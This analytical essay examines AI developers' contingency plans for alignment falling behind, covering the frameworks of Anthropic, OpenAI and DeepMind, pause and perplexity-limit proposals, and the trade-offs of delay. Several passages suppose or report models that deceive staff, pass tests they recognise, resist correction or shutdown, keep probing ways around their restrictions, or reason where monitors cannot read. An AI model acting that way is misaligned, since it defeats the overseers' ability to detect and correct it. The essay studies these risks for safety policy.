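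With so many alternatives available, one company's decision to release or withhold such a model matters less than either side of the debate tends to suggest. Withholding Muse Spark Open would have kept little from anyone, since the best Chinese open models were still ahead of it, and releasing it added one more to the many models researchers could already study. Lehane observes that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. These releases bring public scrutiny as a by-product, but they don't test what scrutiny could do for a frontier model.

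Constantin points out that the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act does not cover frontier models. For weaker models, lawmakers accepted openness in place of some other obligations.

### Finding faults and solving alignment

Having many testers helps most when a fault is rare. If each tester independently has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, a thousand testers together have about a 0.1% chance, and a million have about a 63% chance. More testers don't help if each has no chance of finding the fault. This is nearly the case for a model that behaves well until people can no longer correct it, unless someone can detect its aim by examining its internals.

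Open weights would let more people try such methods, which is a good reason to want them. This could help a great deal if good methods exist and too few people are applying them. But if no existing method works, more people will run the same methods and get the same false reassurance. Pachocki complains that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, which suggests that methods are scarcer than researchers to apply them, at least for systems more capable than humans. Open weights could still help here, because an outsider studying an open model might develop such a theory.

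Zuckerberg makes the more ambitious argument that if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. He reasons that people won't give sensitive tasks to an agent they don't trust. But people adopt agents that seem trustworthy, and those agents may not be aligned. Users' complaints did expose ChatGPT's flattery within days, which supports the case for mass scrutiny, but those users had adopted ChatGPT without waiting for it to be aligned.

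Zuckerberg could reply that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, because agents with different owners will check one another. In Meta's August essay, he rejects the idea of a single benevolent superintelligence because people's values conflict and no technology can satisfy them all. That is a serious objection to some plans for superintelligence. However, his alternative needs agents that reliably serve their owners, so it depends on solving alignment. It also needs agents that fail in different ways. Billions of personal agents might run on a handful of models, and every copy of a model would have the same hidden fault. Zuckerberg would like several companies to build models with different values, which should help, although models from different families also make correlated mistakes.

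Planted faults could also test the many-eyes argument. A developer could publish the weights of a model with harmless hidden faults and offer prizes to people who found them, while an internal team searched a separate copy. If thousands of outsiders found faults that the internal team had missed, the result would support Zuckerberg's 2024 argument. If nearly all the discoveries came from three or four groups with good interpretability tools, the developer could get most of the benefit by giving those groups access to its closed models.

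## What developers say they will do if alignment falls behind

If developers learn too slowly from their releases, and AI-run research doesn't make up the difference, capability will pull ahead of alignment. A developer can prepare for this with a contingency plan, written before anyone needs it. A usable plan has five parts:

1. A measurable trigger, so that people inside and outside the company can tell when the plan applies.
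2. Somebody with the authority to act.
3. A stated action, such as stopping a training run.
4. A way to cope with rivals who carry on.
5. An account of what happens to the promised benefits and their dates.

If a pilot landing in fog can't see the runway by a set height, the plane must climb away. The rule specifies when to act, who decides and what to do. Airlines settle this beforehand because a tired crew that is nearly home is badly placed to decide it. An AI company with a finished model and a rival about to launch is under similar pressure. Competitors may gain if it stops, and it has promised people cures within a decade.

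In July 2025, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's safety index judged that no AI company had anything like a coherent, actionable plan for keeping human-level AI under control. The abundance essays mostly support this judgment. The companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks, contain much more than the essays do.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

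Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Anthropic will also consider it crossed if the pace of progress doubles, which the policy calls "dramatic acceleration", and seems likely to increase further. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at the doubled pace.

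Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, AI could make research far faster without crossing the threshold if something else, such as slower growth in hardware, cancelled the gain. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at its existing rate. That is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but by then the company could depend heavily on AI to do its research. A separate threshold partly covers this case, because it applies to models that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic thinks developers of such models should make a strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage. It expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee that it will.

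Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

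If instead three companies are close to the threshold and one of them is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic may then continue, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. With several companies near the frontier, having at least one careless rival may well be the usual situation.

Anthropic says its previous policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company, if it couldn't put certain required safeguards in place immediately, to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic gave up the unconditional commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to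 do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, stating whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board, must also approve. Anthropic can still use other companies' risks as an excuse, but it is harder to do so quietly.

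### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is simpler and, on paper, stricter. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

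Under OpenAI's rule, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must be sustainable for several months. If capability doubled every four months in 2024, it would double about every 24 days at the faster pace and grow roughly 13-fold in three months, so a company that waited for this evidence would stop very late. The superhuman-scientist test could apply sooner. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if that system were superhuman, the rule would require a halt unless the safeguards were ready.

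These triggers measure capability, so they don't show directly whether alignment has fallen behind. They determine when OpenAI needs evidence about alignment. That evidence could be, for example, that a model has given "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, though the company sets no figure for what counts as sufficiently minimal. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment inside the company but concludes that, without a required level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

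OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are real constraints, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

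OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down. In 2025 OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category but moved these abilities to a list of research topics, saying it did not yet understand the threats well enough. As a result, the abilities most closely tied to losing control of a model no longer have their own threshold for halting development.

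### How OpenAI's trigger worked in practice

OpenAI had to apply its Critical rule in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, it said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and continued the rest.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader slowdown, prompted by both Astra and the Hugging Face breach. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Among the new safeguards, monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

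OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, it released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The episode is evidence that OpenAI's framework is not only for show, because the company slowed down even though doing so hurt it. But the rule required a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and no outsider had to agree that they were good enough. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that carries out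 the framework, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

OpenAI has a clearer plan for individual incidents. If its monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has no such deadline for its research as a whole.

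### Google DeepMind and the independent grades

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take additional precautions, if a model reached a dangerous level before suitable safeguards were ready. By February 2025 the company had added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

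In both of its 2025 indexes, the Future of Life Institute gave no developer more than a D for existential safety, the category that covers planning against loss of control. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* averages overall safety scores from the institute and two other independent graders, giving Anthropic 51%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 27%, and Meta and xAI 17% each. These averages cover much more than contingency planning and predate both Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional commitment and OpenAI's slowdown over Astra.

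### Scoring the essays and the frameworks

The table applies the five-part test to the seven main abundance texts and the three frameworks. "In part" means the writers address the point but leave out something a reader would need to hold them to it.

| Text | Trigger | Authority | Action | Rivals | Benefits and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) | No | No | In part | No | No |
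| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | No | No | No | No | In part |
| OpenAI, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) | No | No | In part | In part | No |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | No | No | In part | In part | No |
| Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit* (2026) | No | In part | In part | In part | No |
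| Pachocki, *An Alien Mind* (2026) | No | In part | Yes | In part | No |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | No |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | No |

Altman gets partial credit for benefits because he puts alignment before wide access to superintelligence, so a delay in alignment would also delay access. The frameworks get partial credit for rivals because their main provision for a careless competitor lets the company relax its own promises. That may protect the company's position, but it does not make the competitor safer.

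None of the frameworks discusses the promised benefits of AI. This is reasonable in a safety document, but the abundance essays don't discuss how a halt would affect those benefits. A patient who reads that AI may cure most diseases within ten years can't learn from the frameworks or the essays how long a halt might delay a cure.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

During 2026 developers increasingly moved from setting their own rules to proposing rules for all developers. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Four days later Altman and Pachocki wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when safety and alignment needed time to catch up. In the same text they promised a "personal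 AGI" for everyone on Earth, but did not explain how a slowdown would affect that promise.

In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, and developers would disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. Unlike the companies, the group attached a date to slowing down. It knows that governments may not listen, but thinks it should still recommend what would be good.

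More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause but did want the option of one.

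The signatories, who included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI work, disagreed about what they were asking for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

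The US government had already stepped in. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government can therefore stop a model, but the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, which makes its interventions hard to plan around.

In September Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This commitment goes further than Anthropic's policy because it doesn't depend on what competitors do, but "as needed" doesn't define a trigger. He also wanted governments to turn voluntary frameworks into mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, agencies or international bodies. Three days later Lehane wrote that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can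 be done safely". Amodei called for slower capability progress in the same month, and Anthropic later delayed part of its next model's training.

At the end of September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear engineers use, but OpenAI called that an aspiration for now.

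### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development based on perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on how capable superintelligence may become and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

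Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The model gives a probability to every possible token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

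OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has measured this on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Because this small change in loss accompanied a large change in ability, companies would have to measure loss precisely to apply any limit based on it.

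Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not pass a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The limit could be set on perplexity, which a company can measure early, before it trains the model to pursue difficult goals. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity falls, so a limit on perplexity would also help restrict reasoning that monitors can't read.

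Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures but pointed out that each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable. A loss of 0.8 at one company might correspond to 0.7 or 0.9 at another. A company could also stay within a limit by choosing code that is unusually hard to predict, which would make its model look weaker.

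Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. Kaplan argued that if companies limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Earlier findings partly support him, since they show that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning.

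The problem of different scales looks solvable. An outside body could test every company's models on a secret collection of code, adjusting for differences in how they divide text into tokens. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is more serious. Companies would need a second limit on what the finished model can do, and models that recognise tests would again be a problem. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post discusses evaluators embedded in the companies, whereas neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Without outside checks, each company would measure its own compliance with the limit.

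### The case against fixing a plan in advance

Developers have good reasons to avoid detailed promises. They can't know which tests will be informative in two years or which safeguards will work, and a bad rule could make a company spend months on the wrong safeguard. Anthropic says that listing specific controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. OpenAI had to rewrite rules that mostly dated from 2023 as soon as a model reached the rules' highest level.

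Developers most often cite competition as a reason not to stop. A company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and influence to a less careful one. The financial pressure is also large, with roughly 40% of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. Many American companies and officials also fear that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. Delay also harms people if AI would otherwise have produced treatments sooner.

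Uncertainty is a reason to revise a plan often, but not to go without one. A company could promise to pause if it can't make a convincing safety case by a set date, without specifying in advance what the case must contain. It could also promise to publish any weakening of this rule 60 days before using it, so that nobody could rewrite the rule during an emergency.

Competition gives developers a better reason to make conditional promises than vague ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each state exactly what they would stop doing if the others did the same. Each would then know what the others would give up in return. Anthropic's policy is a start, but it requires strong evidence about competitors' safeguards, which no one can reliably supply until companies let outsiders check those safeguards. Governments would also have to be involved to restrain a developer that refuses to take part.

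The downsides of delay should influence where a company sets the trigger for a pause. If each pause lasts three months and three out of four alarms are false, the company would lose nine months to false alarms for every real danger it caught. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad the danger is, but people can at least argue about those numbers beforehand. Without a trigger, somebody has to weigh the same tradeoff in a hurry, probably when a finished model is ready for release.

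### Whether developers still have no plan

Some developers now have contingency plans. OpenAI has a written rule for halting development, and it slowed down when a model approached the relevant threshold. Anthropic has promised to delay in two defined situations, and it delayed training this autumn before either had arisen.

The criticism still applies to the case that matters most for the abundance visions, in which capability keeps rising, evidence of alignment gets weaker, and at least one rival continues development. In that case, Anthropic has promised only to consider pausing. OpenAI must halt at a Critical threshold, but it decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and it may relax them under certain conditions if a rival's are weaker. Neither company has named a level of uncertainty about alignment at which it would stop. OpenAI has called for shared limits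 on superintelligence while keeping March 2028 as the target for its automated researcher. It hasn't said what would make it change that date.

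## What remains of the promised benefits if either assumption fails

If developers stopped or slowed down because alignment had fallen behind, some of the promised benefits would arrive anyway. A hospital can use AI to read X-rays even if nobody ever learns to align a superintelligence. Other benefits depend on AI working where people can't check it, and these would come late or not at all. The benefits fall into four groups, according to the kind of AI they need:

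- Narrow tools and present systems, such as cancer screening software, weather models and today's chatbots.
- Supervised AI researchers, which produce proofs or drug candidates that somebody checks before anyone relies on them.
- Autonomous systems beyond human checking, which run whole research programmes faster than people can follow.
- Superintelligence for everyone, cheap enough for billions of people to use as they like.

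### Benefits that need neither assumption

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms.

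The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would be found between screenings if radiologists used AI. There were 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that many Swedish regions have begun using the method.

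Hurricane forecasting has improved in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's AI model forecast three days ahead as well as earlier models forecast two. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that on new storms, by early September, the model's five-day forecasts of storm location were up to 30% better than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the center's.

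Human forecasters still make the decisions about hurricane forecasts. An official quoted in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) says individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next. Lowry explains that forecasters will give up a little accuracy for consistency, because people planning an evacuation need a steady forecast.

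Scientists don't fully understand how DeepMind's model predicts storm strength so well from such coarse data. This matters less than it would for an autonomous AI, because forecasters can check each prediction against the actual storm within days and the model can't act on its own predictions. People can also correct such a system when it performs badly. Last season, a European AI model predicted storm strength worse than simple historical averages would have. In August, its developers introduced a correction that cut its error by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 storms.

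The European developers learned from use, which worked because the failure was visible and they could correct it. Narrow tools therefore need only this easier kind of learning from release, and don't require anyone to learn how to align systems more capable than people.

Present systems could provide some of the benefits that Altman and Pachocki describe, such as help with a medical bill or with starting a small business. These benefits are real, though modest compared with ending most cancer. They depend on hospitals, weather offices and banks continuing to work, so a disaster caused by a more powerful AI could take them away too.

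### Where the cures and cheap superintelligence belong

Amodei's compressed century of biology, in its full form, needs autonomous systems that work beyond what people can check. He calls AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, a proof of principle but a narrow tool. If people had to check each step of his "virtual biologist's" work, they would soon slow it down.

AI researchers supervised by humans could still deliver part of the promised benefits. Amodei's tenfold speedup means about ten major discoveries a year instead of one, and human laboratories could probably test ten. They can check, for example, whether a gene-editing tool cuts DNA in the right place. If human checking limited the speedup to threefold, to take an arbitrary figure, ten years would still bring 30 years of progress.

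Clinical trials are another check, but a slow one. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. At that speed, a drug that AI designed three years after powerful AI arrived would reach patients in year ten or eleven, at or beyond the end of his timetable. He expects very effective drugs to go faster, and wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, for example to predict toxicity.

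This reform could make cures available sooner even if both assumptions failed, because regulators can compare a simulation's predictions with the results of past trials. But if the same AI designed a drug and simulated its effects, and nobody checked the simulation independently, patients would be relying on that AI's alignment.

Altman's promise of cheap superintelligence depends the most on alignment, because everybody would be using systems far more capable than the people who built them. Altman warns that a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people can do a great deal of harm. If eight billion people each gave a superintelligence one task a day, a fault that appeared once in a billion tasks would appear eight times a day. But a halt to more capable models wouldn't stop existing ones from getting cheaper.

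There are also options between full access to superintelligence and none. Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from "avoiding" or "handling" it. Avoiding it means not building superintelligent agents and seeking similar benefits elsewhere, for example from narrow tools and supervised researchers. Handling it means using such agents only in restricted ways. Letting a superintelligence propose drugs but not run a laboratory would be an attempt at this.

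### Failures that people notice and failures that they miss

Suppose a company discovers in 2028 that its newest model has been deceiving its staff. It keeps the model out of the laboratories and goes back to an older one while it tries to fix the problem. Cures then arrive later than promised, and some people die before they come. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. AI couldn't prevent all of these deaths or start preventing them all at once, but even a short delay could mean many more deaths.

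If the company misses the deception, perhaps because errors in AI-assisted safety research hide it, the company may give the model control of laboratories and let it train its successor. By the time anyone discovers the deception, people may no longer be able to stop the model, and all the promised benefits could be lost.

Most unnoticed failures would be less serious. If an AI overstated a drug's benefits, a good trial would probably expose the error before many patients took the drug. Failures are irrecoverable when the system can prevent its own correction or does lasting damage before anyone tries to correct it.

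Suppose the promised benefit is worth 100 points, a failure that people notice loses 15 of them through delay, and an unnoticed failure loses all 100. If the chance of failure is 40% and people notice half of all failures, the expected loss is 23 points. Halving the chance of failure cuts the loss to 11.5 points, while leaving it at 40% but noticing 90% of failures cuts the loss to 9.4. On these invented numbers, better detection helps slightly more than a large improvement in alignment. But detection helps only if somebody acts on it. Bostrom makes a similar point about safety tests, whose value he says depends on whether decision-makers let the results change what they do.

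### The four cases

In the table, learning from release holds if developers can find and fix each generation's faults before the next arrives. AI-assisted research holds if AI can produce alignment methods that work on systems that humans cannot check. The last two columns separate the consequences of failures that developers notice from the consequences of failures they miss.

| What holds | Benefits that arrive | Delayed, if developers notice the problem and stop | At risk, if they don't |
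|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions | All four groups, as fast as trials, factories and fair access allow | Little, apart from pauses for repairs | Benefits that need more than alignment, such as lasting human control |
| Only learning from release | Narrow tools, supervised research and perhaps some autonomous work, in small steps | Most autonomous research, and superintelligence for everyone, until people find alignment methods largely by themselves | Everything, if a company goes faster than it can learn or trusts faulty AI research |
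| Only AI-assisted research | Narrow tools and supervised research | Autonomous research and superintelligence for everyone, until people can confirm that the new methods work | Everything, if the AI doing the research only seemed trustworthy |
| Neither | Narrow tools, and research whose results people or computers can check | Autonomous research and superintelligence for everyone, perhaps for decades | Everything, if development continues |

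If only the assumption about learning from release holds, the world could still get a slower version of Amodei's vision, with large medical gains over a few decades. Developers would have to accept a pace that human researchers could match.

If only the assumption about AI-assisted research holds, the AI may find a working solution that nobody has good grounds to trust. Developers who used it would be relying on luck unless they had evidence that doesn't come from watching models in use, such as a proof or a reliable way of reading a model's internal computations.

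If neither assumption holds, the surviving benefits last only as long as nobody builds the dangerous system. Carlsmith's essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* points out that a world that avoids the problem must either prevent superintelligent agents from ever being built or eventually face it.

### Why multiplying two probabilities misleads

Some of the four cases are harder to reach than others, because each assumption relies on the other. When development is fast, learning from release can keep up only with the help of AI-assisted research. That research requires a trustworthy first agent, and people currently judge whether to trust an agent mainly by testing it and watching it in use.

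Developers could escape this circle by checking a fairly weak first agent with human methods, but only before development became too fast for those methods. Models that behave well only when they recognise a test could also undermine both assumptions, because developers would learn less from each release and have less reason to trust the first agent.

Suppose, for illustration, that each assumption has a 50% chance of holding. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that both hold, a 25% chance that both fail, and a 50% chance that only one holds. Now suppose instead that the assumption about AI-assisted research holds 80% of the time when the one about learning from release does, while each still has a 50% chance overall. The chance that both hold rises to 40%, as does the chance that both fail, and the chance that only one holds falls to 20%.

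| What holds | Chance if independent | Chance if dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions | 25% | 40% |
| Only learning from release | 25% | 10% |
| Only AI-assisted research | 25% | 10% |
| Neither | 25% | 40% |

Because the two assumptions tend to hold or fail together, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold. It also underestimates the chance that both fail, since the chance that at least one holds is 60% rather than 75%.

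### Partial alignment and the cost of delay

A defender of fast development can reply that AI doesn't have to be fully aligned to deliver most of the benefits, and that waiting for full alignment kills people.

Partial alignment is often enough. AI-supported screening missed nearly one cancer in five but was still better than what it replaced. OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for ways around its restrictions, yet its disproof of the unit distance conjecture was correct. In both cases people could check the result, and the system's faults did limited damage. Partial alignment is therefore enough for narrow tools and well-contained supervised research in all four cases. It is enough for autonomous systems only if people can find and correct their remaining faults. If a model behaves well on 99% of tasks but resists correction on the rest, the share of the benefit it delivers may be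 lower than 99%.

The argument about delay is harder to answer. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

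That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the same formula would put it at 33%. With Amodei's lifespan of 150, the average person would have roughly 120 years left and the threshold would be about 67%. Both are still much higher risks than most people would accept for a new medicine. But life expectancy is an average, and few people would risk the years they have left for a small chance of a very long life. Bostrom allows for this caution in his later models, where the optimal wait is somewhat longer.

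He also counts only people who are already alive. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timing. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* defends giving little weight to the distant future, on the grounds that nobody can predict it well enough to justify devastating losses now. This argument applies to people who would wait for the sake of future generations, but not to people who fear for their own lives. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

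In Bostrom's models where safety improves over time, the best course is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects a burst of safety progress during the pause, because researchers could study the real system and use its abilities to speed up their work. These reasons closely resemble the two assumptions, so his case for a short pause applies best where both hold. He also assumes that safety test results match the real risk, so that a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails 80% of the time. A dangerous system that recognised the tests could pass them all and end the pause early.

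If neither assumption holds, waiting adds little safety unless people make progress some other way. Bostrom's model then favours launching early at most levels of risk and never launching if the risk is extremely high. Developers would have to estimate the risk to choose between these, and they would be poorly placed to do so if their tests and their AI-assisted research had both failed.

The harm caused by delay is a good reason not to hold back narrow tools and well-supervised research while developers work on alignment. Such tools and research could also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years for safer superintelligence, because their total risk of death over that time would be lower than it is over ten years at today's rates. He doubts that death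 rates will fall so quickly, because new treatments need long trials and take time to reach patients worldwide. Amodei's reforms to drug approval could shorten some of that wait without anyone having to align a more capable AI first.
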